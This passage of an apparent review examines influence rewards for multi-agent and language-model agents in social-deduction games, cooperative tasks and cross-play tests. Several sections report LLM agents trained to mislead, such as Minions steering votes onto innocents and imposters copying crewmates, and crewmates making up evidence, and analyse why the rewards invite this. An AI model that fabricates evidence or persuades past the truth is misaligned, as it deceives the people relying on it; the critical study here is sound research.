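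A separate experiment in Avalon, where players vote on who goes on each mission, measures influence more carefully. The other players vote once without the speaker's message and again after reading it. If two of four approve the team without the message and three approve with it, the shift in approval is 0.25. After training, the final vote matched the speaker's aim more often for all five models tested, by 10.6 to 21.3 points.

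For full games, Zhang and colleagues combine the parts:

$$R = \lambda_{\text{read}} R_{\text{read}} + \lambda_{\text{inf}} R_{\text{inf}} + \lambda_{\text{aux}} R_{\text{aux}} - \lambda_{\text{fmt}} P_{\text{fmt}} - \lambda_{\text{leak}} P_{\text{leak}}$$

The auxiliary term rewards useful events such as exiling an opponent or protecting a teammate. The format penalty applies when the game cannot interpret an agent's output as a valid move. The leak penalty applies when an agent publicly reveals information the rules require it to keep secret, such as private knowledge of the teams. No term penalises false statements. Zhang and colleagues do not give the weights λ.

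Training compares each game's total reward with the average over a group of games with similar starting conditions. Everything the agent wrote in a better-than-average game becomes more likely, including sentences that had no effect.

### Did more influence mean more wins?

Zhang and colleagues logged the win rate but did not include it in the reward. Over training, wins and influence rose together:

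| Game | Win rate | Reading score | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf, 6 players | 25% to nearly 100% | 0.05 to 0.70 | 0.10 to over 0.60 |
| Werewolf, 9 players | 10% to 95–100% | rose, then fluctuated | rose to about 0.70 |
| Avalon | near 0 to 65–75% | rose to 0.85–0.90 | rose to nearly 1 |

However, the win rate is not a fully independent check, because villagers win Werewolf by exiling wolves, and both the influence term and the auxiliary term reward them for this. Zhang and colleagues also do not report a full-game training run without the influence term, so the curves do not show how many of the extra wins came from influence.

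The trained villagers then faced wolves played by nine other models, in 100 games per model, and won between 72% and 96% of games depending on the model. Across these opponents, the published figures give a correlation of 0.91 between win rate and reading score, but only 0.49 between win rate and how often other players followed the villagers' intended vote. For example, the villagers won 94% of games against Qwen3.7-Max with a following rate of 0.625, but 87% against Qwen-Turbo with a rate of 0.715. With only nine opponents, a correlation of 0.49 could easily be due to chance.

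An experiment with prompts does separate the two abilities, though without any training. Zhang and colleagues asked villagers to write down their beliefs about roles, to plan their influence on others, to do both, or to do neither:

| Villagers' win rate | Neither | Reading only | Influence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 32% | 33% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 16% | 17% | 23% |
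| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 12% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 19% | 21% | 21.5% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 14% | 18% | 16% | 19% |

Qwen3-4B's win rate nearly halved when it only planned influence, but it performed best when it did both. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a persuasive player who suspects the wrong person leading the whole group into the same mistake. The smaller differences, such as GLM-4-9B's three points, may be noise.

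### Roles that win by misleading

In One Night Werewolf, the Minion knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf escapes the vote. Zhang and colleagues trained Minions to pick an innocent player and rewarded them when other players voted for that player instead of the werewolf. The rate of votes for the chosen player rose in all five models, by 2.1 points in Qwen3-4B and 28.7 in DeepSeek-7B. As the Minions' influence on votes grew, the werewolf team's win rate also rose, by 4.1 points in Qwen3-4B and 48.0 in DeepSeek-7B.

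Sarkar and colleagues rewarded both sides, giving the imposters the crewmates' speaking reward with its sign reversed. The imposters therefore gained when suspicion of the true imposter fell. After several rounds in which each side trained against the other, the crewmates won between 51% and 56% of games. The imposters had learned to copy the crewmates' way of talking and accuse somebody else.

Neither study measured deception. Zhang and colleagues recorded votes, role predictions and format errors, but not whether statements were true. In blinded ratings of whole games, the villagers' score for influence and coordination rose from 1.54 to 2.70 out of 5, but honesty was not a rating category. (Zhang and colleagues describe the raters as human but also mention an "evaluator model family", so a language model may have supplied some ratings.) Sarkar and colleagues noticed in the transcripts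 that crewmates "often simply make up evidence" against the imposter, even though the truth would help their side. They did not count how often this happened, and left truthfulness to future work.

Their reward gives crewmates a reason to do this. Suppose a speaker's suspicion is right 60% of the time, and the listener again starts with four equally likely suspects. The speaker can present its suspicion honestly, which leaves the listener 60% sure, or invent evidence to make the listener surer:

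| Listener's belief in the accused | Speaker's average reward, change in probability | Speaker's average reward, change in log probability (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.163 | 0.395 |
| 75% | 0.233 | 0.317 |
| 97% | 0.336 | −0.684 |

A reward based on the change in probability encourages a speaker that does better than chance to be as convincing as possible. A logarithmic reward is highest when the listener's confidence matches the speaker's reliability, because it heavily penalises certainty about the wrong suspect. Sarkar and colleagues use a logarithmic score to train listeners but not speakers, which gives listeners an incentive to discount exaggerated claims, provided they learn quickly enough.

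### Listeners that already trust language

The symbols used by Jaques and colleagues' agents had no meaning at first, and the researchers defended influential messages by arguing that a listener could learn to ignore useless ones. A language model has already learned from human text that "I saw Green leaving the room" is evidence against Green. Speakers can therefore influence listeners from the start of training, without first escaping a babbling equilibrium, but they can also deceive them from the start. In Sarkar and colleagues' games, naming a player made others more likely to vote against that player, and crewmates who hadn't witnessed the murder tended to support other players' claims. In the Minion experiment, the voters were fixed models that could not learn to distrust the Minion.

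Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *The Stackelberg Speaker*, also train speakers against a fixed listener. Their method comes closer to the original counterfactual calculation because it tries several sentences in the same situation. A large language model first writes a draft message, along with three replies that the speaker would like from the next player and three that it would not. A smaller model rewrites the draft in eight ways. A frozen listener model then estimates how likely each reply is after each version u:

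$$R(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{3} \ln P(\text{desired}_k \mid u) - \sum_{k=1}^{3} \ln P(\text{undesired}_k \mid u)$$

If one version makes each desired reply twice as likely as another version, and the undesired replies are unaffected, the first scores 2.08 more. Training subtracts the average score of the eight versions, which plays a role similar to that of the marginal policy. The speaker may be a villager or a werewolf, and unlike a KL divergence, the score depends on whether the listener moves in the direction the speaker wants.

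In Werewolf matches between whole teams, rewriting messages raised the average win rate from 49% to 70%. Sixteen volunteers also played five games each with a mixture of agents. They cast 0.39 votes per game against the best agent when it used the rewriting model and 0.54 when it did not. The agent won 44.1% of games with rewriting and 41.3% without. These differences are small for 80 games, but they are some evidence that the effect extends to people. The messages grew longer during training. *The Stackelberg Speaker* reports wins, votes and scores for achieving social goals, but not how often the rewritten messages were false.

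One remedy is to train the listener to resist influence. *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration* (2025) does this for agents whose partners sometimes give misleading suggestions. It trains the agent to behave consistently with and without a prompt prefix that cancels the suggestion's influence. This training discourages the differences in a listener's behaviour that an influence reward encourages.

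### Cooperative tasks

When agents share the goal of answering correctly, they can be rewarded for how their messages affect the result. In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) trained models to discuss problems over several rounds. A separate verifier model estimates how likely each answer is to be correct. An agent's reward for an answer combines that answer's score with the average score of everyone's later answers. In a two-round discussion without discounting, if an agent's first answer scores 0.4 and the group's second answers average 0.7, the agent receives 0.55 for its first answer. The reward uses no counterfactual, so the agent receives the same credit even if the others would have improved anyway. Park and colleagues also tried bonuses for agents whose answers preceded a change in the majority from wrong to right, and for agents that corrected their own answers. They describe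 the combined gains as "relatively modest".

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a counterfactual to assign credit. One model, the Thinker, writes reasoning for a mathematics problem, and another, the Solver, gives the final answer. The Solver also answers without seeing the reasoning, and the difference in reward between the two attempts is the Thinker's credit. A message that completely changes the Solver's approach but not the correctness of its answer earns no credit. In 13 of the 18 combinations of model and test in the main comparison, this method did better than giving both models the same reward. The gains on the main test, MATH500, were only 1 to 2.2 percentage points, and on another test one model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 45%.

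Chen, Lin and colleagues instead reward a message for how much it ought to change a listener's mind. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), a team has to choose the option with the highest total rating, but each agent sees only part of the table of ratings. For each agent i, a program calculates the probability that the correct option y* is best, given the entries Kᵢ that the agent has seen or received. The team's surprisal is

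$$\Phi = -\sum_i \log_2 P(y^* \mid K_i)$$

and a message's value is the amount by which it reduces Φ. If it raises the probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two listeners, it is worth 2 bits, before a small charge for each statement. Repeating what everyone knows is worth nothing. Questions earn a reward too, based on how much a truthful answer would reduce the surprisal.

The program's estimate depends only on the ratings reported, so a speaker gains nothing by sounding confident. However, the speaker could still invent a rating that happened to favor the right option. Chen and colleagues therefore give a positive reward only if a statement is true and the speaker had evidence for it, and they impose an extra penalty for fabrication. They don't penalize a true statement that temporarily makes the right option look worse, beyond the usual deduction. Separate rewards train the agents to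 use the information they receive.

Three small language models trained this way improved on all seven collaboration tasks they had not seen before. They also had higher total scores than models trained in the same environment on the team's final result alone. The comparison tests the whole set of rewards, including those for using information, so it does not show how much the message reward contributed. The method also needs a training task in which a program can check every claim against a table.

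## Whether the cooperation carries over to other environments and partners

Chen and colleagues tested their language models on tasks that the models had not seen in training, which is unusual in research on influence rewards. Jaques and colleagues tested each group of agents in the game it had trained in, with the partners it had trained with. It therefore remains open whether other researchers would get the same result in the same games, whether the training method works in other games, and whether a trained agent would cooperate in a game it had never played or with agents it had never encountered. There is a fair amount of evidence about the training method, but very little about how trained agents behave in new games or with new partners.

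### Choosing the settings and the runs

The published scores come from the best setting that a random search found for each method, run with five seeds. Jaques and colleagues don't state how many settings they tried, or whether they reported the same runs they used to choose the best setting. If they did, the scores are probably somewhat too high, because luck is likely to have contributed to the best setting's results.

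Choosing the setting with the highest score tends to overstate its performance, and by more when more settings are compared. Suppose all settings are equally good and single runs have a standard deviation of 100 points. The mean of five runs then has a standard deviation of about 45. By luck alone, the highest mean among ten settings will exceed the true mean by about 69 points on average, and the highest among 50 by about 101. Rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds would remove this advantage.

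All methods had this advantage, but perhaps not equally. Jaques and colleagues say they kept the search fair over the settings that the methods share. The influence agents had additional settings to tune, such as the influence weight and how fast it rises, so they may have had more chances to score well by luck. This could hardly explain the 588-point gap between the basic influence agents and ordinary A3C agents in Harvest, but it might matter for the learned-model agents, whose lead there was only 103 points.

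Five seeds can be enough when a difference is large. If two methods were equally good, all five runs of the first would beat all five runs of the second in only one of 252 comparisons, on average. The published error bars are harder to judge. They show a 99.5% confidence interval "over 5 random seeds" within a sliding window of training. An interval based on five independent runs should extend about 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean. If the calculation treated each point in the window as a separate observation, the bars would be much too narrow, because neighbouring points from one run are nearly the same measurement.

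The influence agents also stayed ahead across the five best settings of each method, but those settings were still chosen through a search. A designer who guessed the settings might see much less benefit.

Jaques and colleagues discarded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples. Hughes and colleagues had discarded such runs too, so the practice wasn't invented to favour the influence reward. But Jaques and colleagues don't say how many runs they dropped for each method. If one method often left an agent unable to collect apples, that would be a serious fault, and the published scores would not show it. The return weighted by equality is a useful second check because it penalises unequal runs instead of relying on a cut-off, and the influence agents did better on that measure too.

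### Weights that change from game to game

The best influence weights ranged from 0.146 to 4.825, a factor of 33. Part of this range comes from differences between the versions, such as whether the reward applies to actions or messages and which measure of influence it uses. Comparing the two games within a single version gives a better idea of what a designer would face. The best weight was four times as large in Harvest as in Cleanup for the learned-model version, and 1.75 times as large for the message version.

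*Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a survey, describes the balance between intrinsic and environmental reward as very hard to tune, and says that whether cooperation results may depend on the task. Tuning also weakens one of the method's main attractions, which is that the agents never see one another's rewards. Whoever tuned the weight between the two rewards had to add up all the agents' rewards to find out which value worked. Companies that each train their own self-driving car could not do this without sharing rewards that the method was meant to keep private. They would need a weight that works without tuning, or some way to choose one from behaviour alone.

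### The contrast with a group reward

When Jaques and colleagues added a weighted sum of the other agents' rewards to each agent's own, at least one agent received no reward in every Cleanup solution with a collective return above 20. Ordinary A3C agents reached 89, so this includes practically every solution with a useful return. They searched weights between 0 and 2, and 0.85 worked best in both games.

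That weight suggests why. Suppose an agent cleans the river, ten more apples grow, and the others eat them all. The cleaner's environmental reward is zero, but its training reward is 8.5. If it left the river to eat one of those apples itself, its training reward would rise by only 0.15, so it has little reason to stop cleaning. A permanent division into cleaners and eaters is also an efficient way to produce apples.

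Whether this counts as a failure depends on who owns the agents. A company that owned all five might be happy with it, but five separate owners would not. Weighting by equality suits the case of separate owners, since a group in which two of the five agents share all the apples equally keeps only 40% of its score. Jaques and colleagues did not list the group-reward agents' final scores beside those of the influence agents, so the two are hard to compare on total return.

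### Attempts with another learning algorithm

The original experiments used A3C. Later researchers mostly used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which learns from each batch of experience several times but limits how much each batch can change the policy. If the influence reward works by changing agents' incentives, it should help under either algorithm.

Heemskerk's (2020) master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, combined curiosity with a form of empowerment. Heemskerk trained several kinds of agent in Cleanup and Harvest, with and without intrinsic rewards, and found no conclusive evidence that these rewards significantly changed the outcome under PPO. PPO also failed altogether in Harvest. Heemskerk limits both findings to agents with untuned settings.

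The thesis is weak evidence that influence doesn't work, because an untuned weight could easily be several times too large or too small, and an extra reward can't help much if a learner cannot manage Harvest at all. It is better evidence that one can't simply add the reward and expect cooperation.

The public code also leaves the question open, because it includes the games and the method but no reproduction of the original scores. *An Open Source Implementation of Sequential Social Dilemma Games* (Vinitsky, Jaques and colleagues, 2019) provides versions of both games and a command that trains five agents with the model of other agents. According to the notes in one public copy, Heemskerk developed the code further. The notes include results for untuned PPO, but A3C "remains untested".

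Xiang, Cross and colleagues (2023) made a more careful comparison in *From Centralized to Self-Supervised*. They trained groups of five agents with PPO in Cleanup and Harvest, and tuned each method separately. Their influence agents used the learned-model version of the influence reward. In Cleanup, these agents did only marginally better than plain PPO agents and about as well as agents with a curiosity reward. In Harvest, most methods performed similarly.

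A curiosity reward doesn't measure influence on other agents, yet it helped about as much as the influence reward in Cleanup. This fits the objection that any bonus might change the game enough to raise the return. The comparison doesn't fully test that objection, because Xiang and colleagues did not match the two bonuses in size, and both gains were small. Still, it counts against the idea that influence has a special effect in this game, at least early in training.

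Xiang and colleagues trained for at most a million steps because they wanted to know which methods learn quickly, so their results cover only early training. Jaques and colleagues trained their learned-model agents for 500 million steps, and took 40 million to raise the influence weight in Cleanup to its full value. A method with unimpressive results after a million steps could still do well later. Xiang and colleagues also scored each method at its best point in training, over five episodes. The variation across those episodes shows how much a trained group's play varies, but not how much results vary between training runs.

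Their best agents in Cleanup used social value orientation, which gives each agent a target balance between its own reward and the average reward of the others. The balance is an angle:

$$\text{SVO}_i = \arctan\left(\frac{\text{average reward of the others}}{\text{own reward}}\right)$$

An agent loses reward when the actual angle differs from its target. The best mixed group had an average target of 75° in Cleanup, meaning the others earn 3.7 times as much as the agent, but only 15° in Harvest, meaning they earn about a quarter as much. So this method needs a new target for each game, and it also requires agents to know one another's rewards.

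Xiang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between a group's return and the amount of waste it cleared, and the best groups contained agents that specialised in cleaning or eating and were good at it. The influence reward may not encourage specialisation, because an agent that settles into a role becomes more predictable and so receives less of the reward.

### Training in other games

Several researchers have used the influence reward as a baseline for their own methods, as described earlier. In Yu and colleagues' particle worlds, it clearly raised the team's return in both chases but not in the landmark task. In Consume/Explore, the game Kölle and colleagues used, agents with influence and curiosity rewards earned more than agents with curiosity alone. The influence reward gave no clear benefit in either of Eccles and colleagues' tasks.

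The method seems to work outside the games it was designed for, but not reliably. It helped most in the chase tasks, where predators have to respond to one another's movements to catch anything. Its clear failures were in tasks where a speaker must report something only it can see.

These researchers had no particular reason to get the best out of a baseline, but they had no reason to make it look good either, so the gains in the chases are fairly convincing. A bigger problem for judging cooperation is that Yu and colleagues and Eccles and colleagues used a team reward, so their agents had nothing to gain by free-riding. In Consume/Explore, the incentive to free-ride is weak. The claim that influence leads selfish agents to cooperate against their immediate interests still rests mainly on Cleanup and Harvest, where the one tuned comparison with PPO showed little or no gain.

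### Trained agents in an unfamiliar game

A group that has learned to manage the apples in Harvest would almost certainly do badly if it were moved to Cleanup without further training. The agents would recognise apples and one another, but they would never have seen a river or used a cleaning beam, so their failure would be little evidence of whether they are cooperative. A fairer test would keep the objects and actions the same and change what cooperation requires, for instance by making apples in Harvest grow back at a different rate or in smaller patches. An agent that had learned to leave apples when few remain nearby might adapt, but one that had only learned a route around a particular map would not.

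Jaques and colleagues did not test whether the cooperation carries over to other environments or partners, and no one else appears to have published such a test with agents trained on the original influence reward. The reward would not help agents during the test, because it only operates while they learn. If the agents kept learning in the new game with the reward switched on, the experiment would measure the training method again.

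The closest evidence comes from Martinez and colleagues and Chen and colleagues, who both used unfamiliar tasks. But in Martinez and colleagues' work, the agents that acted on the messages were still learning, and Chen and colleagues' reward measured the information in a message rather than its influence on the listener. The agents in both studies also had no conflict of interest.

### Why strangers are difficult

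Agents that train together can learn to depend on one another's behavior. *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018) reports that agents in cooperative tasks overfitted to their training partners and could not cooperate with a new one. Training each agent as an ensemble of several policies, which other researchers had suggested for competitive games, did not fix the problem. The paper argues that agents need to train with a wide variety of partners, but that it is unclear how to produce that variety automatically.

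Messages make the problem worse, because symbols have no built-in meaning. Suppose a speaker reports which of K equally likely situations it sees, using one of K symbols for each. There are K! possible codes (K × (K−1) × … × 1), and every one works perfectly if the listener has learned it. Now pair a speaker from one training run with a listener from another. If each pair settled on a code at random, the two codes will agree, on average, on exactly one situation out of K:

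| Symbols | Possible codes | Success with training partner | Average success with a stranger | Success by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 120 | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 9 | 362,880 | 100% | 11% | 11% |

On average, an agent communicating with a partner from a separately trained group does no better than guessing. The influence reward does not prevent this, because swapping two symbols throughout a code leaves every KL divergence unchanged. Both versions of the code receive the same reward, so the reward does not lead separate groups to the same one.

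The influence reward also can't show whether a speaker and listener use incompatible codes. If they give two symbols opposite meanings, a listener that trusts the speaker gets every case wrong. But its action still depends completely on the symbol, so the measured influence would be ln 2, or 0.693 nats, the same as if it got every case right. Tests with unfamiliar partners therefore have to rely on the return.

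Signals made by moving might carry over better to new partners. In the Cleanup recording, the influencer moves right when it is going after an apple. A new partner that is also rewarded for apples will head towards them too, so another agent could learn what that movement means without having met that influencer. However, the signal would be much weaker if new partners wander while they wait.

### Tests with unfamiliar partners

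A simple way to test this is cross-play. A researcher trains several groups separately, then mixes their members. If J(i, j) is the return when agents from groups i and j play together, and there are n groups, the cost of meeting strangers is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J(i,i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} J(i,j)$$

A gap near zero means agents cooperate as well with strangers as with their own group. In the nine-symbol example, where each correct report is worth one point, the gap would be about 0.89.

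Jaques and colleagues could have tested cooperation with unfamiliar partners using the agents they had, since each setting produced five separately trained groups. Moving one agent from each group into each of the others would give 20 mixed groups without any more training. Comparing the gap in reward between the original and mixed groups for influence agents and for their controls would show whether the influence reward makes agents more or less dependent on familiar partners. In the message version, I would expect a larger gap for the influence agents because they make more use of their symbols.

 

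Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games, offers a more thorough test. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) calls the agents under test the focal population. They first train in a game, learning its map and rules. They then play test scenarios in the same game with a background population of agents they have never met, without any chance to practise. Some of their own group are usually present too. The test is scored on the focal population's performance. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) describes about 85 such scenarios and proposes adding newer agents to the background populations as learning methods improve.

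In a game like Cleanup, one scenario might add three strangers that never clean, and another might add strangers that clean only after they see another agent do it. An agent that always cleans would be exploited by the free-riders but would do well among the imitators. An agent that learned to clean only when a familiar partner signals might not clean in either scenario. A single average score from training would not distinguish these agents.

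Melting Pot tests cooperation with strangers but not in new games, because the game stays the same. Some results from its games don't involve strangers either. *CoDreamer* (2024), for example, trains communicating agents in four of the games but leaves out the test scenarios, and it replaces individual rewards with the group's total reward.

There appear to be no published scores for influence-trained agents on Melting Pot's test scenarios or in cross-play. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with language models is a slightly closer test. Their villagers faced wolves played by nine unfamiliar models, but those were opponents, and the villagers' allies all shared one policy. It is still unknown whether agents trained with an influence reward cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

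### Rewarding the ability to respond

One proposed remedy for overfitting keeps the idea of influence but measures it differently. Van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, point out that agents trained together may learn to expect a partner's action instead of watching for it. They reward transfer empowerment, the greatest influence that agent k could have on agent j's next action:

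$$\mathcal{E}^{k \to j}(s_t) = \max_{\omega^k} I\big(A_{t+1}^j; A_t^k \mid s_t\big)$$

Here ω is a hypothetical policy used only in the calculation. Agent k doesn't have to follow it, so k can act predictably and still score well, as long as j would respond if k did something else.

An example shows why this matters. Two agents have to cover two landmarks, one on the left and one on the right. Agent k moves first and j follows. Every pair in this table succeeds in training, but replacing k with a stranger that goes left separates them:

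| Trained pair | Influence reward (nats) | Transfer empowerment (nats) | j with a stranger that goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| k always goes right, j always goes left | 0 | 0 | fails |
| k always goes right, j takes the free landmark | 0 | 0.693 | succeeds |
| k picks at random, j takes the free landmark | 0.693 | 0.693 | succeeds |

If agent k always goes right, the environmental reward gives agent j no reason to watch k. The influence reward is zero in that case, whether or not j is watching. Transfer empowerment is positive only if j would respond to a change in k's behaviour, so it favours a partner that can cope with such a change.

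The influence reward might still produce responsive partners in another way. It encourages k to vary its choice, so j has to respond to that choice to succeed. Van der Heiden and colleagues emphasise the drawback that k must keep varying. If the right-hand landmark is much closer to k, going left half the time wastes effort, whereas transfer empowerment lets k take the shorter route every time.

The calculation uses a network q that tries to work out k's action a from j's response a′:

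$$\hat I = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(a \mid a', s) - \ln \omega(a \mid s)\big]$$

In the worked example from earlier sections, a perfect q gives the true value of 0.368 nats. If q is less confident and assigns 0.7 and 0.3 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the estimate falls to 0.252. Errors in q can only lower the average estimate, unlike errors in the learned-model version of the influence reward, which can pay an agent for influence it doesn't have. (The method also relies on a learned model of the environment, whose errors could push the estimate either way.)

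Training changes k's policy and also adjusts j's so that k's action is easier to recover from j's response, much as Eccles and colleagues' listening loss trains a listener to react. Because the number of pairs grows quickly with group size, van der Heiden and colleagues also propose joint empowerment, the greatest mutual information between all the agents' actions and the next state. For a group of five, this needs one calculation instead of 20. But joint empowerment doesn't measure whether agents respond to one another. Two agents in an open field that can each move in four directions have a joint empowerment of 4 bits even if each ignores the other.

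Van der Heiden and colleagues compared their rewards with the influence reward and two standard learners in three tasks: a speaker guiding a listener, particles covering landmarks, and simulated cars merging and overtaking. They report that agents trained with their rewards earned higher rewards, reached them sooner, and succeeded more often. They used transfer empowerment for the speaker and listener but joint empowerment for the landmarks, so the landmark result doesn't directly test the advantage in the table above.

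A follow-up paper, *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation of Transfer Empowerment* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2022), made the speaking task harder. The easy version has three coloured landmarks and three symbols, so the speaker can name the target. The next has six unmarked landmarks and only five symbols, so the speaker does better to steer the listener step by step. The last version adds obstacles. The paper reports that transfer empowerment improved performance across the three tasks. Steering might work better than naming with unfamiliar partners, because a speaker that watches the listener can see when the listener goes the wrong way, though the speaker would still have to learn how to respond.

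All of these tasks use a shared reward, and the partners change only because they are learning too. Van der Heiden and colleagues state that performing well with novel partners at test time is not their focus. Transfer empowerment would not solve the problem of arbitrary codes, because it also has the same value for every code. If a new partner uses the opposite code, a listener that responds strongly to its symbols does worse than one that ignores them. Responsiveness is most useful when an action has the same meaning whichever agent performs it, such as occupying the landmark on the left.
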